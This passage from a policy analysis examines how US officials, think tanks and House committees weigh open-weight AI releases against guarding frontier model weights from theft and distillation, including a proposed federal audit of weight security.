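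In October, the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, tried to combine the two policies. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading laboratories the relief they want from antitrust law, so that they can work together against theft and distillation. In exchange, laboratories that used this relief would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, provided the models passed independent risk evaluations.

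The proposal treats securing frontier models and openly releasing models behind the frontier as complementary, and the evaluations supply the test of danger that the Action Plan lacks. But an open model would have to outperform Chinese ones, be safe to publish, and not reveal enough to threaten the developer's intellectual property. The institute argues that some models meet all three conditions but concedes that the range may be narrow. If releases followed a predictable schedule, a spy would also know how long to wait for a free copy.

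*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 60 percent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that directs traffic to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. The House committees, which published their findings in November, recommended a national open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared testing facilities, government purchases and "lawful access to American frontier models for training".

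That last recommendation would let American developers train open models on the outputs of closed ones such as Claude and GPT, while the government tried to stop Chinese companies from doing the same. But anyone in China could download the resulting models, which could reduce the advantage of stealing closed weights. By Raschka's figures for December, someone who stole Claude Fable 5.2 would have a model 31 points ahead of the best open one, which is Chinese. If frontier outputs helped an American company publish a model 13 points better than the Chinese one, the thief's lead would fall to 18. A model that only matched the Chinese one would not reduce that lead, though it would give American businesses a better domestic choice.

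The committees may think this worth doing. If American companies will build on open models anyway, the government may prefer that they use American ones, even if that narrows the gap. Uren agrees with the recommendation and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hate it.

The politics may soon change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, and that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on severe risks from advanced AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) says the bill as introduced in July bases duties on what a system can do. If that approach survives, a company that published a dangerous model might have much the same duties as one that kept it closed, which is not the case under the August framework.

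### Three readings of the same conduct

Officials' words and actions give some support to each of three views of a developer that publishes some weights and guards others.

**The policies apply to different models and are compatible.** This reading best fits what the administration has done. It has encouraged open models and promised help against theft, sometimes through the same people. Vice President JD Vance evidently sees no conflict between stopping theft and encouraging publication. He warned in 2025 that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their militaries. In November 2026, he and Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who had resigned over a personal scandal. According to *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, they did so partly because they saw him as the protector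 of American open-weight models.

People inside the companies seem to think similarly. On 28 July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI had just signed the letter in favour of open weights. The two positions are compatible if the danger comes from frontier models and the open models are less advanced.

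But officials have assumed this rather than shown it. In its statements, the White House has not identified any ability that would bar a developer from publishing a model. The August framework sorted models partly by whether their weights were open, which is a poor substitute for measuring how dangerous they were.

David Sacks, while he was a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using talk of security to protect its business. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* makes a milder version of this accusation against the leaders of closed-model companies in general. Both accusations concern warnings about other people's open models. A company might exaggerate those dangers to keep customers and still be right to guard its own weights. Anthropic is also a poor example of the inconsistency at issue, because it publishes no Claude weights.

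The charge fits Google and OpenAI better, since they profit from closed models and didn't sign the letter at first. But they then signed it, opposing the kind of crackdown that The Next Web had thought would benefit them most. They may have signed to avoid the criticism that Anthropic received. The administration hasn't acted as if it believed the charge either. Kratsios adopted the closed laboratories' complaint about distillation, and Trump made protecting their intellectual property an aim of his order.

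Officials may see openness as a national asset, whatever its risk. The August exemption is the best evidence that they do. On 24 November a White House official also told Reuters that strong support for open-weight models was the administration's "clear and long-standing policy". On this view, a developer's open releases need no safety justification, and its closed models are a separate matter.

"Whatever its risk" is too strong, however, because some officials considered restricting open models in the summer. In November the administration was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and the two House chairmen wanted to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. These officials value *American* openness. Even that has limits, since Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*,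 found that the White House had left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 critical technologies. The omission is weak evidence, but it seems inconsistent with the administration's praise.

### What officials have not argued

No American official or legislator appears to have argued publicly that developers should spend less on guarding their best weights because they publish others. Export officials came closest in 2025 with the 4E091 rule, but it exempted only closed models weaker than the best published one, as the European Union's code does.

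One reason may be that officials rarely discuss the cost of guarding weights. When they accuse China of theft, they usually mean chip smuggling and distillation, which weight security does not prevent. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) was about these two subjects, as were Kratsios's accusations against Moonshot.

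The most direct proposal on weight security was for a federal audit. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a House bill drafted in June would have had the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine how well companies protect their model weights. The same audit would have covered the security of open-source software. The bill's sponsors later split it into 11 smaller ones, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. An audit could give Congress an independent account of how well developers guard their weights, which both sides of the argument lack.
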